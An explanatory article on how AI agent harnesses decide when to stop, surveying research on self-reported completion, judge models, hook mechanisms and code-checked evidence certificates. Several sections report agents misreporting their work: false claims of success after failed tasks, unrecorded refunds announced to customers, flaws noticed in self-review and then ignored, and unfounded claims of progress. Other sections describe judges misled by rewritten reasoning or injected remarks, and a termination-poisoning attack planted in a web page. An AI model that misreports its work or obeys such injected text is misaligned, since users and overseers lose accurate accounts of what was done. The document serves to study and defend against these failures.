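| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report: 69.9% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal equally often, but Doubao's score for correctly reported goals was 19.7 points higher. InternVL reached the goal in 399 episodes but in 201 of them used up its remaining steps without reporting it. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were movement commands. A harness that waited for InternVL's report would have missed the halt in about half of the runs that reached the goal.

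A model with a small gap can still be unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 has a gap of only 4.1 points because it readily reports success, whether or not it has done anything. A model that declared success at the first step of every episode would have almost no gap, because it would hardly ever reach a goal and then fail to report it.

Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed any relevant object. The models may have misread the images, or they may have reported success to end the episode, but the logs aren't enough to tell which.

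The best evidence for self-judgement comes from the same experiment, where agents that correctly reported finishing did so on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal. A step limit can't match that, because it has to allow enough steps for the slowest run.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents did better when told, after each action, whether the object was too far away and whether something had blocked their path. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of goals reached rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its share of goals correctly reported rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23.0 points, but it ran out of steps without reporting more often (up 8.5 points), and its share of correctly reported goals rose by only 0.9 points. The feedback therefore mainly helped models that already reported well.

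Several of these models are now old, and most software agents get more feedback than VIGIL gives. The clerk's agent, for instance, receives an error message when a page times out. The exact rates are unlikely to be the same in web or office work.

### Claiming success after a failure

An airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success, a premature completion in which the agent's closing message conflicts with the recorded state.

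Advani collected 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. Code checks the final state of the environment to decide whether each run succeeded, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani used text patterns to sort the agents' last messages in the failed runs. The agent claimed completion in 616 of these messages and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 753, while the other 361 were unclear. Human labels for 200 messages matched the pattern-based labels 91.5% of the time.

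False success therefore made up only about 6% of all runs, but it made up 36% of failures, and in those runs the agent left the customer unaware of the failure, intentionally or not. Both figures matter for a harness that trusts the model. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about one claim in fourteen was false.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, 79%, even though it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the runs that Advani inspected, the model reasoned that the action should have worked, without checking the database, and then moved on to informing the customer.

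In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, and write either "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so their wording needs no interpretation. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success". This figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani excluded the other two because they always wrote "success" on finishing, whatever the result, which makes their reports even less useful for deciding when to stop. The AppWorld models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

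When agents failed AppWorld tasks, they falsely claimed success more often on easy tasks (88.2% of failures at the lowest difficulty) than on hard ones (70.1% at the highest). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, and those that admitted failure made 37. A quick finish can look plausible on a short task, and the agent may stop before checking anything.

In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with nearly half in the airline and shop tasks. The telecom customer can check the state independently and is therefore more likely to object to a false claim. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks had such a customer, and it contained just 15 false successes.

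### Asking for a status tag at every reply

A closing message shows what the model reports at the end, when the harness may already have stopped. *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, the paper that surveyed seventeen frameworks, also tests reports made during the work. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to tau2-bench requiring every message to the customer to end with a tag giving the stage of the task.

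| Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act and has changed nothing yet |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task is unfinished |
| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done |

Code determines the correct tag without relying on anyone's reading of the conversation. It replays the run up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and derives the stage from the resulting state before checking the model's tag. The environment's state doesn't distinguish NEEDS_INFO from READY, so either counts as correct before the first change.

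Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four of them ignored the instruction almost entirely, tagging 10.1% of messages at most. The other seven tagged at least 93.2%. Here are the shares of correct tags for four generations of OpenAI models and one Google model:

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
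| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 usually identified their stage correctly at the start and end of the task, but were nearly always wrong in the middle. For the five models whose worst stage was mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong but well-formed mid-task tags indicated a stage before the first action. A harness using these tags would correctly keep the run going. The other 10% to 18% were COMPLETED tags, which would have made the harness stop too early. The mid-task error rate therefore overstates how often a stopping rule based on these tags would fail.

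GPT-6 Astra wrapped all 1,091 of its tagged messages in JSON, a structured data format, and the strict parser rejected every one, so the model scored 0% at each stage. Once Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper, its mid-task reports were all correct. A harness with the strict parser would have received no usable signal even when the model judged the stage correctly, because of how the model formatted its reports.

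At completion, the same model reported the correct stage only 48.1% of the time, and every wrong answer was an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar drop, from 94.7% correct mid-task to 63.6% after completion. A harness that waits for the model to report COMPLETED would keep these agents running after the environment had already counted the task as done.

There may be good reasons for this caution. Of GPT-6 Astra's 135 messages after completion, 18 came after it had transferred the customer to a human, which was the correct end of those tasks. It marked none of them COMPLETED, perhaps because the customer's problem was still unsolved. Another 42 came before the customer had written anything like "thanks" or "it works", and it marked none of those COMPLETED either. It tagged 65 of the remaining 75 correctly. Waiting for the customer to confirm a repair is sensible, even if the benchmark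 counts the task as finished a message earlier. But Wang and colleagues identified the confirmations by keywords and do not claim that caution caused the errors.

In a further test, there is no customer, and the model ends the run by calling a function named "done". In one run, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, but the agent called "done" after measuring only 27.5. GPT-4.1 called "done" and scored zero on 63 of the 114 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. Some of these may not be false claims of success, since a model might also call "done" because it can't get any further.

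### Having the right stage and not reporting it

Real conversations don't contain equal numbers of messages at each stage, so Wang and colleagues built a controlled test, StageIF. It has 12 scripted scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support. In one, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify the participants. The script pauses after the meeting has moved, and the model has to write the next message. Since the script records which steps are done, the correct stage is fixed before the model answers.

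Each scenario has five such checkpoints. The model should report at four of them and call a tool without reporting at the fifth. To score at a reporting checkpoint, the model must write to the user instead of calling a tool, include a report, format it properly and name the right stage. If the model fails, the test records which requirement it missed.

Seven models completed the main test. Six of them were significantly less accurate while work remained than when the task was finished, by 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B was correct in 97.9% of cases when the task was finished and in 2.9% when one step was done and another remained. GPT-5.5's accuracy differed by only 4.2 points, which could be due to chance.

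Reports that named the wrong stage explain little of this. They made up at most 13.6% of answers at any stage, and less than 2% at every stage except after the first action. More often, the model left out the report or called the next tool when it should have reported. In the meeting example, it would send the notifications without reporting first. The user probably wouldn't object, but a harness that needed the report to decide whether to continue wouldn't receive it.

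Wang and colleagues told the models which stage the task had reached, to test whether not knowing it was the cause. For the six models with a clear gap, this could have closed at most a sixth of it. A reminder placed just before the answer reduced omitted reports from 25.4% to 16.6% at the two checkpoints where action was available, but models called a tool instead of reporting about as often as before. So most of the problem in StageIF is that models have the stage information but fail to report it.

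When asked only to add a marker to the final reply, nine models complied 99.0% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for reporting the stage throughout the task. This favours a single finishing signal over repeated stage reports, at least when the history is a fixed script. It doesn't show that a model will finish the task, or recognise that it has finished, in a run it carries out itself.

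Research agents have a related problem with more serious effects. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 800 runs, in which eight combinations of harness and model each attempted 100 research tasks. The agent reviewed its own report at the end of each run, and in 82.5% of runs it found a critical flaw but submitted its conclusion unchanged. In one run on forecasting a building's heating and cooling load, the agent diagnosed a broken baseline that it could have fixed with one line of code, but it left the baseline alone and opened the abstract with the faulty claim.

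Fei and colleagues compared a judging agent with human experts on 50 runs, then used it to assign these labels. The experts agreed less about failures of self-review than about failures that leave a file as proof, which makes the 82.5% figure less certain. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for self-judged stops, because the model had written down the reason to continue and the harness still allowed the run to end.

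### Handing the last step to someone else

In another StageIF experiment, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine models, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, even though the task was just as incomplete as before.

The models may have understood the situation and used "completed" to mean only that their own part was done. If another system has to notify the participants, the agent has nothing left to do. But a harness that treats the tag as covering the whole task would still close it with nobody notified. The experiment changed two things at once, so we can't attribute the rise to the missing tool alone.

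The clerk could run into the same problem. If the agent loses its browser after seven suppliers and a message says that a colleague will collect the other three, the agent may mark the table as complete. To avoid this, the harness would need separate signals for "the task is finished" and "I can do nothing more".

### Two ways to end the same tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether reporting errors lead to unfinished tasks. Eight models worked through the 12 scenarios six times each, with real continuations instead of fixed scripts, and the researchers judged success by the environment's state. In one set-up, the model had to mark its stage, and the harness used that marker to decide whether to continue or stop. In the other, the harness stopped when the model made no tool call. The completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower with the marker (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4).

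Among the runs that used completion markers, 22.7% ended with the marker missing and only 1.6% ended with a false claim of completion. A designer who guarded only against overconfidence would therefore have missed the more common failure.

The 13.0-point difference does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule. Both set-ups used the same user messages, but only the marker set-up included instructions for reporting the stage, and those instructions could have changed how the models worked. Subtracting the 22.7% from the failures would not isolate the effect either, because some runs that lost their marker might have failed anyway. A test of the rule alone would give both groups the same instructions and have the harness act on the marker in only one group.

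Treating the absence of a tool call as a stop signal can also stop a run by accident, as in the pump example. In these rollouts, 45.5% of runs under such a rule stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted, which handed control to a user who had nothing to add.

### When every change looks like an improvement

Some tasks have no natural end. An agent told to increase sign-ups on a website can always try another change, so it should stop when changes no longer help. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested whether an agent can tell when this happens. The agent edited a sign-up page for six cycles per run. After each edit, a simulator that the agent could not access calculated how many visitors would sign up.

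Over nine runs, the agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, the number of sign-ups stayed the same or fell. In three of these runs, the harness accepted a change whenever the agent claimed that it helped, and so it accepted all 18. Sign-ups in those runs peaked at 95.0 on average and ended at 76.7. Here is one of the three:

| Cycle | The agent's change | Sign-ups afterwards |
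|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two preliminary steps | 47 |
| 2 | Rewrote the page with a clear headline and button | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added text about other users above the button | 98 |
| 5 | Added an email field to the page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a named customer's testimonial | 91 |

The best time to stop was after the third cycle. A rule that ended the run when the agent stopped reporting progress would never have triggered, because the agent reported progress every time. The later changes are all ordinary marketing advice, and nothing in the agent's text distinguishes them from the earlier ones.

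In these three runs, the agent could not determine the state of its task because the harness never showed it the sign-up numbers. The accurate report would have been "I can't tell whether this helped", but the agent never gave it.

Park and Choi also ran a task whose goal was fully visible. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. When changes were accepted based on the agent's own claims, half of the accepted changes did not increase the number of requirements met. After satisfying all five requirements, the agent kept polishing the wording and adding placeholder text. It could have checked the list, so missing information doesn't explain why it continued.

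Both experiments used only one working model and three runs per condition. The harness fixed the number of cycles, so the experiments measure whether the agent's claims could support a decision to stop, not when the agent would have stopped by itself. The simulator's measure of success was also narrow. It rewarded removing the verification step, which a real company might regret if many of the new sign-ups were fake.

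### Letting the agent give up

An agent can also stop because it judges that further effort is useless, which saves money if it is right but causes a false halt if it is wrong. In one run from the study by Fei and colleagues, an agent gave up on the part of the task that mattered most.

The agent had to recover physical quantities from simulated data in six problems. Its score was the average improvement over a reference method. After four attempts the average was −2.03, almost entirely because of one problem about fluid flow, which scored −12.1. The agent correctly identified this as the dominant problem in its log and announced "one focused attempt" on it. When that attempt failed, the agent concluded that the data were too limited and never returned to the problem.

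The agent spent the rest of its budget on a problem where it already beat the reference, raising that score from +0.38 to +0.79. This raised the six-problem average by 0.07, whereas improving the fluid problem from −12.1 to −9.1 would have raised it by 0.5. The agent may have been right about the data, but its earlier attempts had raised the fluid score from −56.5, so one failure was weak evidence that no more progress was possible. Because the agent kept working on the other problem, a harness watching for inactivity would not have detected that it had stopped working on this one.

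Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, measured what happens when agents may give up on a whole task. One method tells the working model in its prompt that it may exit. The other calls the same model separately after every step to ask whether the run should end, yes or no. They also combined the methods, ending the run only if the working model confirmed a "yes" from the separate call.

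They tested four open models, all now old. These are the results on the 134 household tasks of ALFWorld, with the share of tasks completed and the average number of steps:

| Model | No early exit | Exit instruction | Separate yes-or-no call | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1%, 33.4 steps | 14.2%, 15.9 steps | 20.9%, 9.6 steps | 21.6%, 16.8 steps |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1%, 19.0 steps | 61.2%, 13.8 steps | 70.2%, 13.4 steps | 80.6%, 17.0 steps |
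| Mistral 7B | 20.9%, 34.8 steps | 14.9%, 23.9 steps | 11.2%, 24.9 steps | 17.2%, 32.7 steps |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2%, 25.9 steps | 31.3%, 17.4 steps | 57.5%, 20.5 steps | 57.5%, 25.7 steps |

The paper describes the loss of performance as minor, which fits only some of the results in its table. Llama 3.1 8B with the separate call, for example, lost about two percentage points of success and used less than a third as many steps, but Mistral 24B with the exit instruction lost nearly half of its successes and used about a third fewer steps.

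The comparison also understates the benefit of early exit. Without early exit, the simulator ends a run when the agent reaches the goal or uses up its steps, so adding it can save steps only in runs that would have failed. In most real work, nothing detects success for the agent, and an agent with no way to exit would run to its limit.

To measure the harm, Lu and colleagues compare how much of each task the agent completes with and without early exit:

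progress lost = max(progress without exit − progress with exit, 0)

The formula counts only the tasks on which the agent did worse. With the combined method, Llama 3.1 70B made more progress overall than without early exit (84.0% against 81.1%), but the formula still gives a loss of 5.8 points. Some of the reported harm is therefore ordinary variation between two runs of the same task. The drop in completed tasks is a more reliable measure, and for Mistral 24B with the exit instruction it is too large to dismiss as noise.

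Neither method was consistently better. In ALFWorld, the separate call preserved more successes than the exit instruction for three of the four models. In BabyAI, where the agent moves objects around a grid, the ranking reversed for Llama 3.1 8B. The model completed 41.1% of tasks with the exit instruction, the same as without early exit, but only 16.1% with the separate call, which ended its runs after 6.6 steps on average.

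## Does a second model or a check of the evidence decide better?

The separate yes-or-no call that Lu and colleagues tested used the same model as the agent it was judging. A harness can instead take the decision away from the working model, either by giving the goal and the record of the run to a judge model or by running code that compares the agent's claims with recorded results. Persuasive text in the record has no effect on the code, but someone must spell out the goal beforehand. A judge model can check whether the agent has met almost any goal that a user can put into words.

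### Why the working model should not mark its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate work higher when the conversation presents it as their own. In the coding part, models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. They gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the patch appeared in the user's message. The project's tests showed which patches worked.

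The chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for broken patches, and a run should continue when its patch is broken.

Telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had just written it. More hidden reasoning did not consistently help. So a harness can get a better verdict from the same model by asking in a fresh conversation. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

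*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. A fresh conversation doesn't remove this tendency. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that found the preference extends to models of the same family, so a small model from the same company may not be a neutral judge either.

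An engineer at Anthropic found that agents praised mediocre work when they graded their own designs and programs. A separate evaluator, which clicked through the finished application as a user would, was also too generous at first. It found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions over several rounds before its grading seemed reasonable, but found it much easier to correct a separate evaluator than to make the working agent critical of itself.

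In one comparison, a single agent and a system that added a planning agent and an evaluator each had to build a program for making video games. The single agent's games did not respond to the controls. The larger system produced a playable game at more than twenty times the cost, but the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone because the planning agent may also have helped. With a stronger model, many tasks no longer needed the evaluator because the working agent could do them alone.

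### How Claude Code tests a goal

Claude Code has a command, /goal, that puts a judge model at the end of the loop. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes the procedure:

1. The user types a condition of up to 4,000 characters, which also serves as the agent's first instruction.
2. The agent works until it stops calling tools, which would normally end the run.
3. The harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default Anthropic's Haiku.
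4. The judge returns a verdict with a short reason. "Not yet met" restarts the agent with the reason as guidance, "met" ends the run as achieved, and "impossible" ends it as failed.

The judge can read only what the agent has brought into the conversation, and it cannot open files or run commands. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a passing test run.

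For the pump prices, the clerk's condition might require ten prices in the table, each with the page it came from. If the agent stops after the seventh price and writes that it will continue, the judge should send it back to work. If the agent guesses the last three prices instead, that is harder to catch, because the judge has to compare the table with the pages in the conversation. Guessed prices would meet a condition that required only ten prices in a table.

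The clerk could add "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. That looks like a step limit, but no code enforces it. The harness counts the turns only to show the user how long the goal has been running. The agent reports its progress against the clause, and the judge decides from the conversation whether the limit has come. (A turn here is everything the agent does before it would hand control back to the user, so one turn can contain many steps.)

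Claude Code's harness does enforce a limit in code. According to Anthropic, it lets the run end once the check has refused eight times in a row with no tool call in between. This stops an agent that only replies to the judge, but a single tool call interrupts the sequence. If supplier 9's site stays down and the agent reloads it before every report, the limit never applies. Ending the run then depends on the judge answering "impossible", the clerk clearing the goal, or an error such as an exhausted credit balance.

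The same mechanism, called a Stop hook, lets developers supply their own check, which can be a script, one call to a model, or a second agent that reads files and runs commands. A script that runs the tests doesn't rely on what the working agent wrote, although an agent that can edit the tests could still make them pass. To prevent endless refusals, Anthropic's sample code lets the agent stop after the hook has sent it back once, even if the tests still fail.

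### The same command in Codex

OpenAI added a /goal command to its coding agent, Codex, at the end of April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). The name is the same, but the working model itself makes the decision. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the goal text is both the starting prompt and the completion criteria, which Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* adds that the harness's prompts require the model to do an audit first, comparing the goal with files, test results and other evidence.

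After reading the evidence, the model decides whether the work is done, so this is a self-judged stop with an instruction to be careful, despite the guide's claim that "the evidence decides whether it is done". The model also decides in the same conversation where it did the work, which is where Khullar and colleagues found the weaker ratings. The audit may do better than those ratings because the model can consult test output, whereas the raters had only the patch and the source files.

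| Feature | What decides | What it can see | What limits the retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, /goal | A small separate model | The condition and the conversation | Eight refusals in a row without a tool call |
| Claude Code, agent hook (experimental) | A separate model with tools | Files and the results of its own commands | The same, plus up to 50 rounds of tool use per check |
| Claude Code, script hook | Code | Whatever the script reads | Eight refusals in a row without a tool call |
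| Codex, /goal | The working model | Its own conversation | A token budget, and no automatic restart after a turn without a tool call |

When the Codex budget runs out, the agent summarises its progress and names the next useful step, and the harness does not count the goal as complete.

### Judges that believe the record

A judge that reads the conversation sees the agent's account of its work as well as the results. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested how much that account matters, using 800 recorded runs of web agents. A model rewrote the reasoning the agent had written before each action but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine judges then decided whether each run had succeeded.

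In one run, the agent had to book a hot-spring package starting on 30 March but clicked 31 March. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed the run because of the wrong date. It then passed a version with rewritten reasoning, in which the agent claimed that it had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed it, although the record still showed the click on 31 March.

Invented progress of this kind had the largest effect. It reversed 41.8% of GPT-4o's failure verdicts and raised the model's rate of wrongly passed runs by 27 percentage points. A more confident tone with no new claims had a smaller effect, typically 5 to 10 points. Some judges were less affected than others, but their accuracy on the original records did not predict which ones.

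Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the increase in false positives from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the reasoning from the record prevents it from misleading the judges at all, but they then recognised fewer real successes, with a drop of up to 13 points for o4-mini. In a stopping check, a false positive ends a run too early, and a missed success keeps a finished agent working. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that such fixes mostly make the judge stricter without improving its ability to tell real progress from invented progress.

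All of these judges are old, and the false reasoning was written on purpose, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary agent would mislead a judge. But an agent can produce such text without bad intent. In Advani's study, agents told customers about refunds that the database did not contain, and a judge reading only those messages would have had no reason to reject them.

### Giving the judge tools

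A judge that can query the database would see that there was no refund. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such access protects a judge from a misleading remark. Four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, received the full record of an agent's run and tools for inspecting the result. Each judged every run three times without a remark and three times with one, and the majority verdict counted. The remark said that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict.

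The remark overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case the agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. The judge counted the rows and found all 200, but failed the run anyway because the supposed expert had.

When the two Claude judges changed a verdict from right to wrong, they usually investigated, stated the correct conclusion and then overrode it. This happened in 67% of such changes for one judge and 75% for the other. The two open-weight judges more often cut the investigation short or invented evidence. A panel of three models assigned these causes, so the percentages are less certain than the fact that the verdicts changed.

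For the Claude judges, the wrong flips were also more common in longer investigations. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that telling a judge to look harder won't help. But the correlations are weak (0.21 and 0.23), and difficult runs may produce both longer investigations and less reliable verdicts.

On four of the five sets of tasks, a false report of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false report of success did. Such a judge would therefore be easier to mislead into keeping a finished agent running than into letting an unfinished one stop. A false report had about half as much effect in the middle of the record, written as a message from the working agent, as it had in the judge's instructions or at the end of the record. Text from a supplier's website would also arrive in the middle, but as a tool result, which Brown and colleagues did not test.

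The best defence was an added line telling the judge that earlier verdicts might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, this cut the rate at which the remark changed a correct verdict to a wrong one from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the rate at which the remark corrected a mistaken verdict from 30% to 12%. The line's writers knew what kind of remark the judge would see, so the line would probably work less well against text they had not foreseen.

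### A certificate that code can check

Jason Liu calls the certificate design in *When May an Agent Stop?* Evidence-Carrying Termination. The program that decides takes three inputs:

- The trusted requirements, *R*, list every item the answer must contain, what each item must be about, how many results must support it, and which calculations the agent may use. The agent cannot change them during the run.
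- The ledger, *E*, holds a receipt for each tool call. A receipt records which tool ran, whether the call succeeded, what the result was about and where in it the value stood, with fingerprints of the request and the response.
- The certificate, *C*, comes from the agent. For each item it gives a value, the receipts that support it and the operation that produces the value from them.

The decision is a function of these three, *V*(*C*, *E*, *R*), with only two possible results, COMPLETE and CONTINUE.

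The clerk's requirements would list ten prices, one per supplier, each for the same model of pump, from a page fetched today, and copied without change. They could add an eleventh item, the lowest price, which the agent may calculate only by taking the minimum of the ten. For supplier 4, the agent's certificate might claim £412, cite the receipt from step 8 and name "copy" as the operation. The program then makes these checks in order:

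1. The certificate carries the correct fingerprint of the task description.
2. It names the right task, and its fingerprint of the ledger matches the ledger as it now stands.
3. The ledger has no duplicate or conflicting receipts, and the certificate contains every required item and no forbidden extras.
4. For each item, the receipts cited exist, the calls succeeded and the results passed validation.
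5. The number of receipts is right, and they concern the right supplier, pump and date.
6. The requirements permit the operation and its exact settings.
7. The program repeats the operation on the recorded values and gets the value claimed, within any tolerance the requirements allow.

If a check fails, the program returns CONTINUE with a code for the reason, and the agent can try to repair the fault. An error inside the program also produces CONTINUE. Applied to the clerk's run, the checks would catch these faults:

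| What went wrong | The check that fails |
|---|---|
| The table stops after seven prices | 3: a required item is missing |
| A guessed price cites a page that the agent never opened | 4: the receipt does not exist |
| Supplier 8's page loaded but contained only an error message | 4: the result did not pass validation |
| Supplier 6's price is for a different pump | 5: the receipt concerns the wrong product |
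| The page gave £480 and the agent wrote £840 | 7: repeating the operation gives another value |

Check 5 can catch the fault at supplier 6 only if the ledger records which pump the price belongs to. The code that Liu calls the adapter has to read this from the page and record it. If it records only that supplier 6's site returned a number, check 5 has nothing to compare.

Supplier 9's site is dead, so the request times out and leaves no successful receipt. Because all ten prices are required, the program would return CONTINUE indefinitely. It can prevent a premature completion, but it can't end a hopeless run. Liu leaves that to a separate rule, under which a run may be declared stuck only after the agent's chance of recovery has been considered.

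### The test on recorded situations

Liu first tested the design on snapshots of runs, each taken at the point of deciding whether the agent could stop. The tasks were questions about small invented databases, such as looking up a value, adding up a group or comparing two dates. Two independent programs computed every answer, and their results had to match. Each of the 36 test tasks had one sound snapshot and eight faulty ones, for a total of 288 faulty snapshots. The faults included a missing item, evidence about the wrong subject, a citation of a receipt that did not exist, and a value altered after the agent had retrieved it.

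| What decides | Faulty snapshots passed as complete (of 288) | Sound snapshots refused (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| A completion word from the agent | 252 | 0 |
| The agent's self-check | 252 | 0 |
| A simple critic from an existing project | 252 | 0 |
| A judge model that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| The evidence check | 0 | 0 |

In this test, shortcuts in the critic's code decided every snapshot without calling a model, so its 252 approvals of faulty snapshots don't measure a model's judgement. They show what can happen when a component called a critic approves anything that looks finished. The critic declared the other 36 stuck, so it never gave the correct answer, CONTINUE, on a faulty snapshot.

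Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge that had the full record, is the fairer comparison. It passed 19% of the faulty snapshots and refused half of the sound ones. At these rates, if half of an agent's attempts to stop were faulty, with the same mix of faults as in the test, 28% of the runs this judge let through would be unsound. It would also send the agent back to work after half of its correct answers.

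A snapshot is "faulty" here if the record doesn't support its answer, even if the answer is correct. A reference check with access to the correct answers still passed 144 of the 288 faulty snapshots, presumably because their values were right and only the support was missing. A clerk who gets the right price from a badly documented run may not mind, but couldn't distinguish it from a lucky guess by looking only at the finished table.

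Liu also chose the faults to match the obligations a certificate has to meet, which gave the evidence check a large advantage. When Liu removed the repeat calculation, all 36 altered values got through, and without the test for missing items, all 36 incomplete answers did. Removing the check on whether a call had succeeded changed nothing, because another check caught the same snapshots. The zero therefore shows that the program does what its design specifies, but not how often unforeseen faults would get through.

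### The test on live runs

In the second study, a model continued the work after each refusal. Each new task had two starting states, one where the evidence was already sufficient and one with something missing that the agent could still obtain. The agent had at most four attempts to finish and three extra tool calls. Liu ran every combination three times and set aside two tasks that tested a dishonest ledger, which left 66 runs per method from each type of starting state. The controller in the table is the critic with its original surrounding code, which gives a stuck agent one chance to recover.

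| What decides | Stopped without support (of 66 incomplete starts) | Refused although ready (of 66 complete starts) | Finished with support (of all 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 47 | 0 | 84 |
| Critic's controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Judge with the full record | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence check | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The evidence check prevented every premature stop and finished five more runs than the controller. A difference that small could be chance, but the result rules out a large drop in completions from strict checking. The judge made fewer premature stops than the critic but finished the fewest runs, because it kept rejecting answers that were ready.

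The incomplete starts were harder than the total of 97 suggests. The evidence check refused none of the 66 complete starts, so if those all finished, only 31 of the 66 incomplete ones did. In the other 35, the agent apparently used up its attempts without producing a valid certificate. The user then sees a failure instead of a false success, but the work still isn't done.

On average, the evidence check used 0.9 more attempts, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds of model time per run than the controller. It cost about $2.50 more per thousand runs. Writing the requirements and the adapter probably costs far more, but the study doesn't estimate that cost.

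The live runs included three kinds of fault that were not in the first study. The evidence check allowed no premature stops in 18 runs with these faults, while the controller allowed 6. This is mild evidence that the design works on faults other than those it was developed with, though Liu had also specified the new faults in advance.

The comparison between judge and code is based on 22 invented tasks and one model from mid-2025. A current model would very likely be a better judge than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and could make far fewer than its 18 premature stops and 21 needless refusals. A better working model would also produce more valid certificates. The zero in the last row depends much less on the model, because the rule is that no run ends as complete unless all the checks pass.

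That rule works only if its inputs are right. If the clerk forgets to require prices without tax, a table that mixes prices with and without tax passes. If the adapter records a false result, the fingerprints still match, because they show only that nobody changed the record afterwards. Liu's guarantee is that the recorded results support every required claim if the requirements are adequate and the adapter records results accurately. It doesn't cover whether the supplier's page is true.

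### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

This method suits the clerk's task unusually well because the ten suppliers are known, the clerk needs one number from each, and every number has a source page. A small change to the task can make the method unsuitable. If the clerk asks for every supplier that sells the pump, nobody can list the required items beforehand, and no receipt can prove that there isn't an eleventh supplier. If the clerk asks which supplier is the most dependable, the agent has to weigh reviews, delivery times and guarantees, but Liu permits only operations such as copying, adding, comparing and ranking.

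The same applies to a persuasive letter, a clear summary or an attractive web page. Code can confirm that the summary has under 300 words and that every quotation appears in the source, but not that it covers what matters. Checking that requires a person or a judge model, and judge models have shown leniency and openness to suggestion.

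## Can injected text keep an agent running?

Text on a page written by a stranger can keep an agent running if the agent decides for itself when to stop. This attack, called termination poisoning, changes what the agent treats as part of its task, so that it continues after it has done what the user asked.

In the pump task, the attack could work like this:

1. The agent opens supplier 4's page, which gives a price and also claims that a valid comparison needs further checks.
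2. The page stays in the conversation for the rest of the run, so a single visit is enough.
3. After the tenth price, the model compares its work with the clerk's request and with the extra requirement. If it accepts the requirement, the table looks incomplete.
4. The model calls another tool, and the harness continues the loop.

Unlike the unbounded loops that programmers write by mistake, this one needs no fault in the harness.

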